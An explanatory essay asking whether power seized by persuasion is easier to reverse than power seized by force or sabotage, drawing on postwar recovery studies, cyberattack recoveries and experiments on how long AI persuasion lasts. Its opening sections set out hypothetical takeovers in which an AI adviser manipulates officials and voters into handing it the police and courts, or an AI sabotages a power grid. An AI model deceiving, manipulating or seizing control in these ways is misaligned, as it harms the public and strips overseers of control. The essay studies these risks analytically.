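# Is power won by persuasion easier to reverse than power won by force or sabotage?

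## What does it mean to reverse a seizure of power?

A takeover happens when someone gains control over a society's main decisions against its members' will or without their informed consent. Armies, revolutionary parties and elected presidents have all done it. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think it could also be done by an AI system with aims its makers did not intend (a "misaligned" system), or by a group of people with a very capable system. Most of this research concerns prevention, as Gruetzemacher notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Much less of it examines whether people could get back what they had, and whether their chances would depend on how the new ruler came to power.

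In one hypothetical country, an AI adviser earns the trust of ministers and then of voters, and over several years persuades them to give it control of the budget, the police and the power to appoint judges. Nobody dies, the power stays on, and most citizens tell pollsters that they approve. In another, an AI system disables the power grid and the networks the government uses to issue orders, then takes command of whatever still works. Life-support machines stop, and almost everyone knows that something terrible has happened and wants it to end.

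*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) borrows a distinction between passive and active loss of control from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until nobody can oversee them effectively. In active loss of control, the AI system works against oversight. The blacked-out country is plainly an active case. The persuaded country looks passive from outside, but less so if the system set out to win people's trust. It would not need everyone's trust. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, influencing the leaders is enough, because they then influence those under them.

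### Persuasion, manipulation, force and sabotage

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. Noggle points out in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) that this definition covers honest argument as well as physical force.

Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or support through communication, whether honest or deceptive. When it works, people act willingly. According to *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that try to sway one another, the target comes to prefer the requested action. Manipulation is persuasion that hides its aim or bypasses a person's judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and the target can test the evidence. They also distinguish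 attempted manipulation from successful manipulation. In their experiments with 10,101 people, how often the AI model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed beliefs or behaviour, so a population exposed to frequent manipulation attempts may not have changed its mind much.

Philosophers still disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and notes that some writers doubt any definition will work. Noggle adds that people also use the word for changing a situation without changing anyone's mind. For example, a party that redraws electoral districts can win seats without changing any voter's opinion. Undoing that requires changing the boundaries back, and informing voters can at most help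 bring that about. It is therefore clearer to count such moves as changes to institutions and to keep "manipulation" for what persuaders do to minds.

Force gains compliance through violence or the threat of it. People who obey at gunpoint may not change their opinions. Sabotage disables or destroys systems that others depend on, by physical or digital means, and it can affect people even if nobody has tried to convince or threaten them.

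Real seizures of power mix persuasion with force or sabotage. *AI Deception* (2023) uses the terms soft power (appeal, prestige, persuasion) and hard power (violence, threats, economic coercion) for the ways an AI system might gain control over people, and argues that deception helps with both. In one scenario from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), AI systems deceive people into deploying them widely and then use the positions they have gained. In another, they use hacking or persuasion as steps toward extorting or attacking people. The means also strengthen each other. *Inter-Agent Influence* suggests that a threat works better when it comes with a justification that helps the target feel reasonable about giving in.

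Sabotage in particular would be hard for an AI system to rely on alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a rogue system would depend on human industry for its electricity and hardware until robots are as dexterous and common as people. If it blacked out a country, it would still need engineers to run the power stations it meant to keep, and it would have to convince, pay or frighten them. "Power won by persuasion" is therefore shorthand for power won mainly by persuasion.

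### Four measures of reversibility

The most careful work on what "irreversible" means comes from environmental law. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests that reversible and irreversible may be the ends of a continuum. People can often return developed land to its original state, and even replant a lost forest, but sometimes the price is prohibitive, and sometimes no amount of money would be enough. Applying this idea to takeovers gives four measures of reversibility, and a takeover can score well on one and badly on another.

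The first measure is whether people have any way to restore the earlier state, because the other measures mean little if they don't. An arrangement is locked in if the people living under it can no longer change it. Work on AI loss of control often distinguishes between control that would be extremely hard to regain and control that would be impossible to regain.

How long a reversal takes also matters. A two-day blackout and a two-year blackout may both end with the same grid back in service, but many more people would die during the longer one. If a country regains self-government after sixty years, most of the adults who lost it will have died.

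Reversing a seizure of power can take lives and liberties as well as money. Cutting the electricity to data centres might stop an AI system, but it would also stop whatever else ran on that electricity. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that speed alone is a poor test of recovery, because a recovery that rebuilt infrastructure while concentrating power or closing off future choices would be inadequate.

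The last measure is the remainder, meaning whatever nobody can restore, however much they spend. Deaths are the clearest example. Sunstein also includes goods that people do not value on the same scale as money, such as a species or a friendship, because even generous compensation does not make up for losing them. Sunstein's later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) adds the possibility that something can be done about a loss, but outsiders can never know whether it is enough. That fits damage to minds better than damage to buildings. An inspector can count the substations that are working again, but it is much harder to establish that a person who spent ten years taking an AI adviser's word for everything now judges matters as they would have without it.

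If the remainder included every loss, no seizure of power could be fully reversed. Time runs one way, so any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. As Sunstein remarks, even where divorce is easy, a couple will have been married for the years in between. Similarly, a gentle takeover that ended peacefully after five years would still have deprived other people of five years of decisions. For a useful comparison, the remainder has to include only large and lasting losses, and deciding what counts as large requires some judgement.

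These measures are easy to confuse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks scenarios by severity and by "persistence", meaning the difficulty of interrupting the harm while it unfolds. The paper compares this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence therefore differs from irreversibility, since a society could be good at stopping harm and bad at repairing it, or the reverse. The paper also uses a single estimate of economic damage for both rankings, so its chart cannot show a scenario that is mild but lasting, as the persuaded country might be.

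### Beliefs, institutions and losses

A takeover can change three kinds of thing that may then need reversing: people's beliefs, wants and loyalties; the organisations and institutions through which a society acts; and the country's population and physical assets, such as bridges. These can recover separately, so a campaign that restores one may not restore the others.

Suppose journalists in the persuaded country prove that the AI adviser lied for years, and two thirds of the public stop trusting it within a month. The adviser still rules, because it appoints the judges who would hear a challenge to its authority and it directs the police. Now suppose soldiers in the blacked-out country retake the control rooms within a week and remove the usurper. The transformers are still burnt out and the patients are still dead. Engineers could also restore the electricity while the usurper stayed in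 office.

International law on reparation for atrocities treats these tasks as distinct. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006) list five forms of reparation for victims of gross human rights violations. Restitution should return victims to their original situation "whenever possible", for example by restoring their liberty, citizenship, home, job or property. Compensation covers damage that can be valued in money. Rehabilitation means medical, psychological, legal and social help. Satisfaction includes an end to continuing violations, disclosure of the truth, public apology and the search for the disappeared. Guarantees of non-repetition concern institutions and include civilian control of the armed forces, independent courts and reform of the laws that allowed the abuse. A person counts as a victim whether or not anyone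 identifies or convicts the perpetrator, so the duty to repair applies even while the ruler is still in power. The document covers beliefs in less detail, providing for an accurate record of what happened and for human rights education but not for any procedure to restore the beliefs people once held.

How a takeover is carried out does not fully determine what it changes. A persuaded army can flatten a city, and people who live for decades under threat may come to believe what they at first only recited. Extreme cases still show how much one of the three can change without the others. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course and of any realistic means of restoring it, and they allow that people might stay alive and prosperous throughout. Such a loss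 need not involve physical destruction. They add that handing over decisions does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss would become permanent if those ways of reversing it disappeared.

Few works describe such outcomes concretely. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Of those 12, four ended in human extinction, two ended in disrupted infrastructure, and one concerned the manipulation of people. The team excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. Anyone comparing the two imaginary countries must therefore rely heavily on the history of human rulers.

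### How long rulers last, and why comparisons mislead

Historical comparisons of regimes often rest on the hazard rate, which is the chance that a regime still in power falls within the next year. Take a constant hazard rate of 5%. After one year 95% of such regimes survive, after two years 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and after *t* years 0.95 to the power *t*. Half of them have fallen when that figure reaches 0.5:

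*t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

So the median survival is about 13.5 years. The mean is longer, at 20 years, because a few regimes last a very long time. Doubling the hazard rate to 10% cuts the median to about 6.6 years.

Hazard rates can change over time, and this can make a large difference to reversibility. Suppose some regimes face a 10% risk of losing power in each of their first five years and 2% a year after that. Their median survival is about 13 years, almost the same as under a steady 5% risk. But after fifty years 24% of them are still in power, compared with 8% under the steady risk. Survival in later years is therefore a better guide to lock-in than the median, which may suit shorter-term concerns.

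A regime's survival so far, even for seventy years, is weak evidence that it is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about AI catastrophes. They argue that failure to recover by a chosen date shows only that recovery had not happened by then, and that a claim of irreversible loss needs an explanation of why recovery would remain impossible.

The harder problem is selection. People who want to rule choose the means that suit their country and resources, and those same circumstances affect how long they last. In an invented example, suppose every regime in a fragile state has a 10% yearly risk of falling and every regime in a solid state has a 2% risk, whatever its route to power. Suppose also that 80 of 100 rulers who used persuasion take over fragile states and 20 take over solid ones, while 20 of 100 rulers who used force take over fragile states and 80 take over solid ones.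 In the first year, the average risk of falling is 8.4% for the persuasion group and 3.6% for the force group. Power won by persuasion looks more than twice as easy to reverse, even though the route has no effect. If the two groups' numbers were swapped, it would look harder to reverse, and the route would still have no effect.

A related distortion is that histories of regimes include only successful seizures. Rebels who defeat a strong army are probably well organised and committed, and those qualities may also keep them in office. Their long rule might then be due more to the difficulty of winning, which weeds out weaker groups, than to the violence itself. Comparing countries with similar wealth or armies helps, but it cannot adjust for factors nobody recorded.

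Prevention also changes the share of takeovers that people could undo, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe. Suppose people could undo 60 of 100 possible takeovers, and new safeguards then prevent 50 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. The share that people could undo drops from 60% to 25%, even though the number of irreversible takeovers has fallen from 40 to 30.

### Two intuitions

Many people first assume that power won by persuasion is easier to reverse, and this view is very hard to fault if the measure is what can never be restored. People who have been persuaded sometimes change their minds back, as when voters regret their votes or believers leave their churches. The persuaded country still has its engineers, hospitals, archives and all its people, so it could act if opinion turned. In the blacked-out country, some losses are final on the first day, and no later change of opinion or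 government can bring back the dead.

On the other hand, persuaded people may not want to be rescued. Aldous Huxley made this argument to George Orwell in a letter, republished by Gizmodo, about Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Huxley expected rulers to find that "suggesting people into loving their servitude" satisfied the lust for power as fully as flogging them into obedience, and more efficiently. The blacked-out country has casualties, but its public knows it has an enemy, whereas would-be liberators of the persuaded country face a contented majority. If they act anyway, they start to look as if they are seizing power themselves.

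The reply that such contentment does not count has some merit, since manipulation, as Noggle notes, appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. But somebody has to decide whose consent was defective, and the people in question will say that theirs was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tactic that makes this harder to settle, in which the manipulator leads a person to doubt their own judgement and so to rely on the manipulator's advice. A population manipulated in this way by an AI adviser would ask the adviser whether to stop using it. Some people might even help the AI stay in power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that, as emotional attachments to AI systems deepen, some individuals will try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons, though it stresses that nobody knows how common such motives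 are.

Huxley's version of the worry relied on infant conditioning and on hypnosis under drugs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate wildly what hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal messages can do. Philosophers also discuss "global manipulation", the reprogramming of most of a person's mental states at once, but they usually imagine it being done by supernatural or neurological means, or by radical indoctrination. The worry does not depend on manipulation this complete, because a ruler who already controls the police and the courts may need only enough satisfied or unsure people to keep the rest from acting together.

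The two intuitions are compatible because one concerns the losses that remain after a recovery and the other concerns whether a recovery ever begins. The persuaded country could be left with smaller losses after a recovery but be less likely to begin one. How much less likely depends on how quickly beliefs fade once the persuader stops promoting them, and on whether a persuader in power would ever have to stop.

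## How fast do cities, economies and infrastructure recover from destruction?

Bombing campaigns are the best evidence on how well a society can replace what violence destroys, because the damage was enormous, it ended on a known date, and some places escaped it. Economists have compared heavily and lightly bombed places in Japan, Germany and Vietnam, and in most comparisons the difference had shrunk or disappeared within a generation.

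### Bombed cities in Japan and Germany

Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), followed 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. Allied raids destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities they targeted and killed 300,000 people. Davis and Weinstein treated each city's share of the national population as a normal level plus a disturbance. If a fraction ρ of the disturbance remains from one period to the next, a city's growth after the war should include (ρ − 1) times its wartime change. This coefficient is 0 if the loss was permanent and −1 if the city fully recovered. Because cities also grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to bombing, Davis and Weinstein used only the part of the wartime change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings.

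The coefficient for growth between 1947 and 1960 was −1.05, which amounts to full recovery. After adjustment for each city's prewar growth, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city needed 15 to 20 years to recover.

Most of the people missing from these cities in 1947 were still alive. In the 144 cities with recorded casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population, and most of the other missing people had left because their homes had burned down. The atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most. Government reconstruction money explains little of this recovery. The four cities with the heaviest destruction grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.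 Davis and Weinstein give more weight to location, because a harbour or a river crossing is still as useful after a fire. In a later paper on 114 cities, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, they found that bombed cities typically regained their share of manufacturing as well.

These results concern only the relative sizes of cities, so if every city in a country lost a tenth of its people, the test would detect no damage. The Japanese results show that people went back to the same places, but they don't measure how much the country as a whole lost in the war.

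German cities recovered more slowly, and those in East Germany hardly recovered at all. In *The strategic bombing of German cities during World War II*, Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) applied the same test to 103 cities, where the larger ones had lost about 40% of their dwellings on average. In the west, the coefficient was about −0.5 by 1963, meaning that roughly half of the wartime shock had gone, but in the east it was practically zero. The 2002 version of the paper reports that 16 of the 19 western cities that had lost more than a quarter of their population were back to their pre-war numbers before 1961, while four of the five eastern cities with similar losses never returned to theirs.

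Between 1950 and 1961, West Germany built 3.1 million homes and set out to restore its big cities, while East Germany built 0.5 million and focused on new industrial towns. Brakman and colleagues think the different economic systems most likely explain the gap, although they studied few eastern cities. If they are right, the speed of physical recovery depends heavily on who governs afterwards, and a ruler who had seized power by force would choose what to rebuild.

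Factories that survive a war can still produce little if their workers have nowhere to live nearby. Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, found that West German urban industry had idle capacity because it was short of workers, and that the economy stayed badly dislocated until the urban housing stock was rebuilt.

### Vietnam, and the limits of local comparisons

Japan and Germany were industrial countries with educated populations. Vietnam was among the poorest countries in the world when its war ended in 1975, and American forces had dropped at least three times the weight of bombs on Indochina that they had used in all of the Second World War. A country that poor might fall into a poverty trap, in which people stay poor because they have too little to save and invest.

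Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, looked for such traps in 584 districts. About 70% of the bombs and other ordnance had fallen on a tenth of them. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. Comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could mislead if pilots tended to hit places that were already poor, so they used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South. The heaviest bombing fell near that line, which foreign negotiators had fixed in 1954 for reasons unrelated to local economic prospects.

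Miguel and Roland estimated that an average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. The average poverty rate was 41%, so the effect was small at most. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster. Literacy was no lower, and access to electricity was, if anything, better. In a 2023 corrigendum, they corrected an error that had placed the districts about two degrees of latitude too far north, and reported that the main findings were largely unchanged.

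One reason is that much of the bombing hit forest and farmland, where there was little to destroy and much of the vegetation could grow back. Most displaced families also seem to have gone home soon after the fighting stopped. State investment helped too, with the more heavily bombed provinces receiving on average 31% more per person than the others between 1981 and 1985.

That transfer also complicates the result. If less damaged districts paid to rebuild the others, the gap between them would close even if the whole country became poorer than it would otherwise have been. Miguel and Roland say their method cannot measure the national loss. They note that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, though the two countries differed in many ways besides the war. They also warn that countries that recover well are more likely to collect the statistics such studies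 need, so the worst failures may be missing from the evidence.

According to *Apocalypse Laos* (2021), however, the legacy of American bombing in neighbouring Laos has held back economic growth and the shift to more productive kinds of work, and the country remains one of the world's poorest.

### Why losing people differs from losing buildings

The standard growth model explains why an economy might bounce back from bombing. In the version Miguel and Roland use, output is

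*Y* = *A* *K*^α *L*^(1−α),

where *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* covers everything else that makes them productive, including technology and institutions. Let α be one third, a common textbook value. If bombs destroy half the capital and nothing else changes, output falls to 0.5^(1/3), or about 79% of its old level. The return on an extra unit of capital rises by about 59%, because each surviving machine now has more people wanting to use it. Investment becomes more attractive, and the economy grows quickly until it has replaced what it lost.

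If the country instead keeps its capital but loses half its workers, output falls to about 63% of its old level and the return on capital falls by 37%. Investors have no reason to hurry to invest, since there are already more machines than people to run them. The model also treats workers as interchangeable, so it leaves out the extra harm when the only people who knew how to do something die or leave.

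*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings, with each shock hitting some departments harder than others. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments normally differ), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect did not persist. Dismissing star scientists did far more damage than the average dismissal.

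Research depends unusually on a few people, so the contrast may be weaker in fields such as road building. Still, German departments suffered a lasting loss even though many of the dismissed scientists were alive and working in other countries. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, found both kinds of damage early in the war with Russia. The war had damaged buildings or equipment at 22% of top universities, and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing under a foreign affiliation.

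### National economies after war

Studies of whole countries find weaker recovery than studies of bombed cities. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that, across a large set of rich and poor countries, output partly rebounded after civil wars but showed no significant rebound after financial crises. However, Mueller (2012), in a comment on the paper, found that its coding of civil wars misrepresented their impact. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any other crisis in the study.

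Newer data support Mueller's ranking, though with a smaller loss. *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, covers 170 outbreaks of conflict between 1946 and 2024 and compares each affected country only with countries that had no conflict in the same period. Output fell by about 3% at the outbreak and about 7% within five years, and the loss was still visible after ten. It was typically larger than the losses from financial crises and severe natural disasters.

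They also studied 158 endings of conflict. Employment recovered first, while capital and productivity stayed low, and even under lasting peace the rebound was modest compared with the wartime loss. Where fighting resumed, output did not recover at all. These findings fit the growth model badly, because it predicts an investment boom once the fighting stops. Data on individual firms suggest that recovery was weak partly because many could not get the money to rebuild. A high return on capital does little to help firms borrow if lenders expect another war or the firms have no collateral left.

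These findings are compatible with the Japanese ones. A city can regain its rank even if the national economy stays smaller than it would otherwise have been, and Japan also stayed at peace after the war. A country that had lost its electricity and whose usurper still faced armed resistance would be more like the countries that relapsed in the IMF data than like Osaka in 1950.

Ukraine shows what physical recovery might cost today. UNDP's *Updated Ukraine Recovery and Reconstruction Needs Assessment Released* (2026) reports the joint annual estimate by Ukraine's government, the World Bank, the European Commission and the United Nations. Direct damage had passed $195 billion by the end of 2025, and recovery would cost almost $588 billion over ten years. That is nearly three times the country's annual output, so spreading the cost evenly would take a little under 30% of a year's output annually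 for a decade. Transport, energy and housing each need around $90 billion or more, and clearing explosives and debris needs almost $28 billion. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s reconstruction needs rise 12.2% over year* adds that $20.3 billion, or 3.5% of the total, had already been financed.

The same assessment puts economic and social losses at $667 billion, more than three times the physical damage. Much of that is work, trade and services that never took place, which rebuilding cannot recover. Ukraine may also be short of workers as well as money. According to UN Ukraine (2026), millions of working-age Ukrainians are abroad and 58% of firms report a lack of workers.

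### Recovery from sabotage

Sabotage can stop a system without destroying much of it. How long the stoppage lasts depends on whether people can work around the damage, whether a clean copy of the lost data exists, and how long it takes to make new parts.

In December 2015, a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. Crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The companies' control systems took much longer to recover, and for months staff did some of the computers' work manually. Ukraine restored power quickly partly because its grid was old enough to run by hand. A more automated grid with fewer trained crews might have taken longer to restore.

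NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, wiped computers at companies around the world. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled some 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, helped by luck. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana from the network before the software reached it, which preserved the only surviving copy of the records that determined who could use which systems. Without that copy, Maersk would have had to reconstruct the records.

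The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover recovered more slowly in 2025. After a cyberattack at the end of August, its factories stopped production for about five weeks, then restarted in stages. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many of these were suppliers that had not been attacked themselves but lost money because Jaguar Land Rover stopped ordering from them.

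All three recoveries relied on machines that still worked or that someone could buy. Large power transformers, which raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it near towns, are much harder to replace. Manufacturers build most of them to order, using a special steel that few mills make. One transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so delivering it can require special vehicles and reinforced roads. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks, or about a year and a half to four years.

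Grid operators can handle the loss of a few transformers. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 at a substation near San Jose, California, and the utility rerouted power to avoid a blackout during 27 days of repairs. Spares and rerouting work in such cases because the rest of the grid is intact. If a country lost 500 large transformers and the world's factories could supply it with 100 a year, the last replacement would arrive after five years. Meanwhile, hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators would need another source of power, and some people would die before that power arrived.

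Continuing attacks make the delay longer. UNDP reports a rise of about 21% in damaged or destroyed energy assets in Ukraine since the previous assessment in February 2025, even though crews kept repairing the grid. Repairs cannot restore the old system while attackers destroy equipment faster than engineers can replace it, so the blacked-out country would have to stop the saboteur before most of the recovery times above began to apply.

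### When there is no intact outside

Almost every recovery described here drew on something the destruction had missed. About 80% of the Japanese cities in Davis and Weinstein's study were virtually untouched, and Vietnam's less damaged provinces could help the others recover. Nearly 11 million refugees moved to Germany after the war, outnumbering the Germans who had died. Maersk drew on its office in Ghana. Ukraine depends on foreign aid and imports, and a country waiting for transformers depends on factories abroad that still have electricity.

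A global catastrophe could remove all these supports at once. If every region were damaged, workers would have no undamaged region to return from, and no foreign lender could finance the rebuilding. The statistical studies compare damaged places with less damaged ones, so they cannot show how places would recover if all were badly damaged.

Recovery could then fail if the number of skilled survivors falls below a threshold. Suppose that restarting an industry requires 20 different specialisms, and that five people know each one. If every specialist has a 50% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of the five survives is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. The chance that all 20 specialisms survive is 0.97 to the power 20, or roughly 53%. If each person's chance of surviving is halved to 25%, the chance of keeping all 20 drops below 0.5%, more than a hundred times lower. Today a country missing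 one specialism could hire someone from abroad or send people there to learn.

Real survivors would have books and machines to study and could fall back on simpler technology, so they might be able to relearn skills that none of them had. But relearning takes time and people who can be spared from growing food. A small population might need most of its members to grow food, and could lose more knowledge as its remaining experts aged. The bombed countries in these studies offer little guidance on how small a population would be too small to recover, because none of them fell below that threshold.

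A city's population can return to its former size even though some of its losses are permanent. Hiroshima had regained its population by 1960, but with other people in place of those the bomb had killed.

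## How much of a changed opinion remains once the persuader stops?

Researchers can test how quickly persuasion wears off by changing people's opinions and questioning them again months later. Many recent experiments use AI chatbots as the persuaders. In the longest of these, about 15% of the change remained after a typical gap of ten months, although studies with shorter gaps disagree about how fast the rest disappears.

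### How the experiments work

Participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually about a policy, on a scale such as 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign some of them to talk to a persuader, while a control group chats about something unrelated or has no conversation. Then everyone rates the statement again. If the persuaded group now averages 60 and the control group 50, the immediate effect is 10 points. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask both groups to rate the statement once more. If the gap is then 4 points, retention is 40%. They still need the control group because the news may have changed everyone's views in the meantime.

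Studies that test whether persuasion lasts usually lose some participants before the follow-up survey, so those people's later views are unknown. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with about 2,300 Americans. More than a month later, participants had kept about 34% of the change in their preference between the candidates. But 16% of them did not return, and the figure fell to 25% when the team assumed that they had all gone back to their original views.

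The immediate effect in that experiment was only about 3 points, which left little to detect a month later. When the team compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups at follow-up, the gap was 26% of its original size, but they could not distinguish it from zero. The 34% comes from a more sensitive method, which relates each person's change straight after the conversation to their change a month later. This method doesn't rely purely on random assignment, so anything else that moved a person's opinion both times could inflate the result. Lin and colleagues think this very unlikely, because only the conversation, which lasted about eight minutes, separated the first two ratings.

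### From one month to ten

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test on British political issues, with 29,560 participants in their first study. Some of these people talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and gave their opinions again a month later. By then, 36% of the immediate effect remained from one round of conversations and 42% from another. A debrief at the end of the original session may have led some participants to discount what they had heard.

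In another experiment, more than half of a chatbot's effect on opinion lasted five weeks. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to persuade 5,198 people that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points, or 57%, remained after the five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy had almost the same effect at both times. However, only 3,412 participants, about two-thirds of the sample, took the second survey.

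In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in typed conversations about British policies. In September 2026 they re-contacted the roughly 4,000 people whom the models and humans had tried to persuade, and 2,782 rated the issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero. They had not registered this follow-up in advance, which would have helped show that they did not pick their analysis after seeing the data, but they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

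A half-life makes these figures easier to compare. Suppose an effect fades at a constant rate, and a share *R* is left after *t* months. The time it takes to halve is then

*h* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(1/*R*).

For the one-month figures of 36% and 42%, *h* is 0.68 and 0.80 months, or about three weeks. For the ten-month figure, *R* is 1.9/12.9, or about 0.15, and *h* is about 3.6 months. Given the uncertainty in the 1.9 points, *h* could be anywhere between two and five months, still well above three weeks. If the 12.9-point effect had kept halving every three weeks or so, only about 0.002 points would have remained after ten months.

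One explanation is that changes in opinion fade quickly at first and then slowly. For example, if 15% of an effect were permanent and the rest had a half-life of 17 days, about 39% would remain after one month and 15% after ten, which fits both studies. The fit would be equally good if that 15% faded over several years instead of being permanent. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) offers some support for rapid early fading. In that study, 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about either how Republicans think or cats and dogs. Among the 924 who returned a week later, most of the warmth towards Republicans produced by the first kind of conversation had gone.

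But the one-month and ten-month studies used different AI models, issues and participants, so the newer models may have produced longer-lasting changes. To settle this, researchers would have to question the same people several times over a year. Even then, an average would not show how the remaining change was spread across people. A retention of 15% could mean that everyone kept a small part of the change, or that 15 in every 100 persuaded people kept all of it and the rest kept none. The difference matters for reversibility because the second outcome would leave a committed minority who might defend a new ruler long after most people had lost interest.

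All these participants also went home to families, newspapers and political parties that the experiment had not influenced. Their return toward their earlier opinions resembles the recovery of the bombed Japanese cities, which drew people back from an undamaged countryside. If a persuader had changed the minds of a whole country, people would have fewer unpersuaded friends to argue with, and their opinions might return more slowly or settle somewhere new.

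### Studies that found little or no fading

Two small studies from 2026 found that changes in opinion were just as large after two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a less capable relative. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view of some of the acts. Among the participants it pushed towards strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later, but this comparison includes only 26 people.

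Regression to the mean could also explain some of the change. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody talks to them, because part of the first answer was chance. The chatbot pushed ratings in the same direction, since it was instructed to argue for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint of 5 and for strictness when it was below. The control ratings stayed steady, but they had started at about 5.4, already too close to the midpoint to regress much. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this explanation out. A study with so few participants still needs repeating before it is strong evidence against one that re-contacted 2,782.

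*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) used a larger sample of 400 people. Half of them worked with a chatbot on exercises about recognising the limits of their own knowledge. Their self-rated humility rose by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale compared with the control group, and the gain was the same size two weeks later. But the margin of error was wide enough that about half the gain could have faded. Participants who had just studied the benefits of humility may also have learned which answers sounded humble.

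Two weeks is a short test. An ordinary political effect, with a half-life of about three weeks, would still have more than 60% of its strength after 14 days, and a small study could easily fail to detect the fading.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted two months. If the effect had faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the one-month study, it would have shrunk to between 13% and 18% of its original size by then. The result suggests that some beliefs stay changed much longer than opinions about policy usually do.

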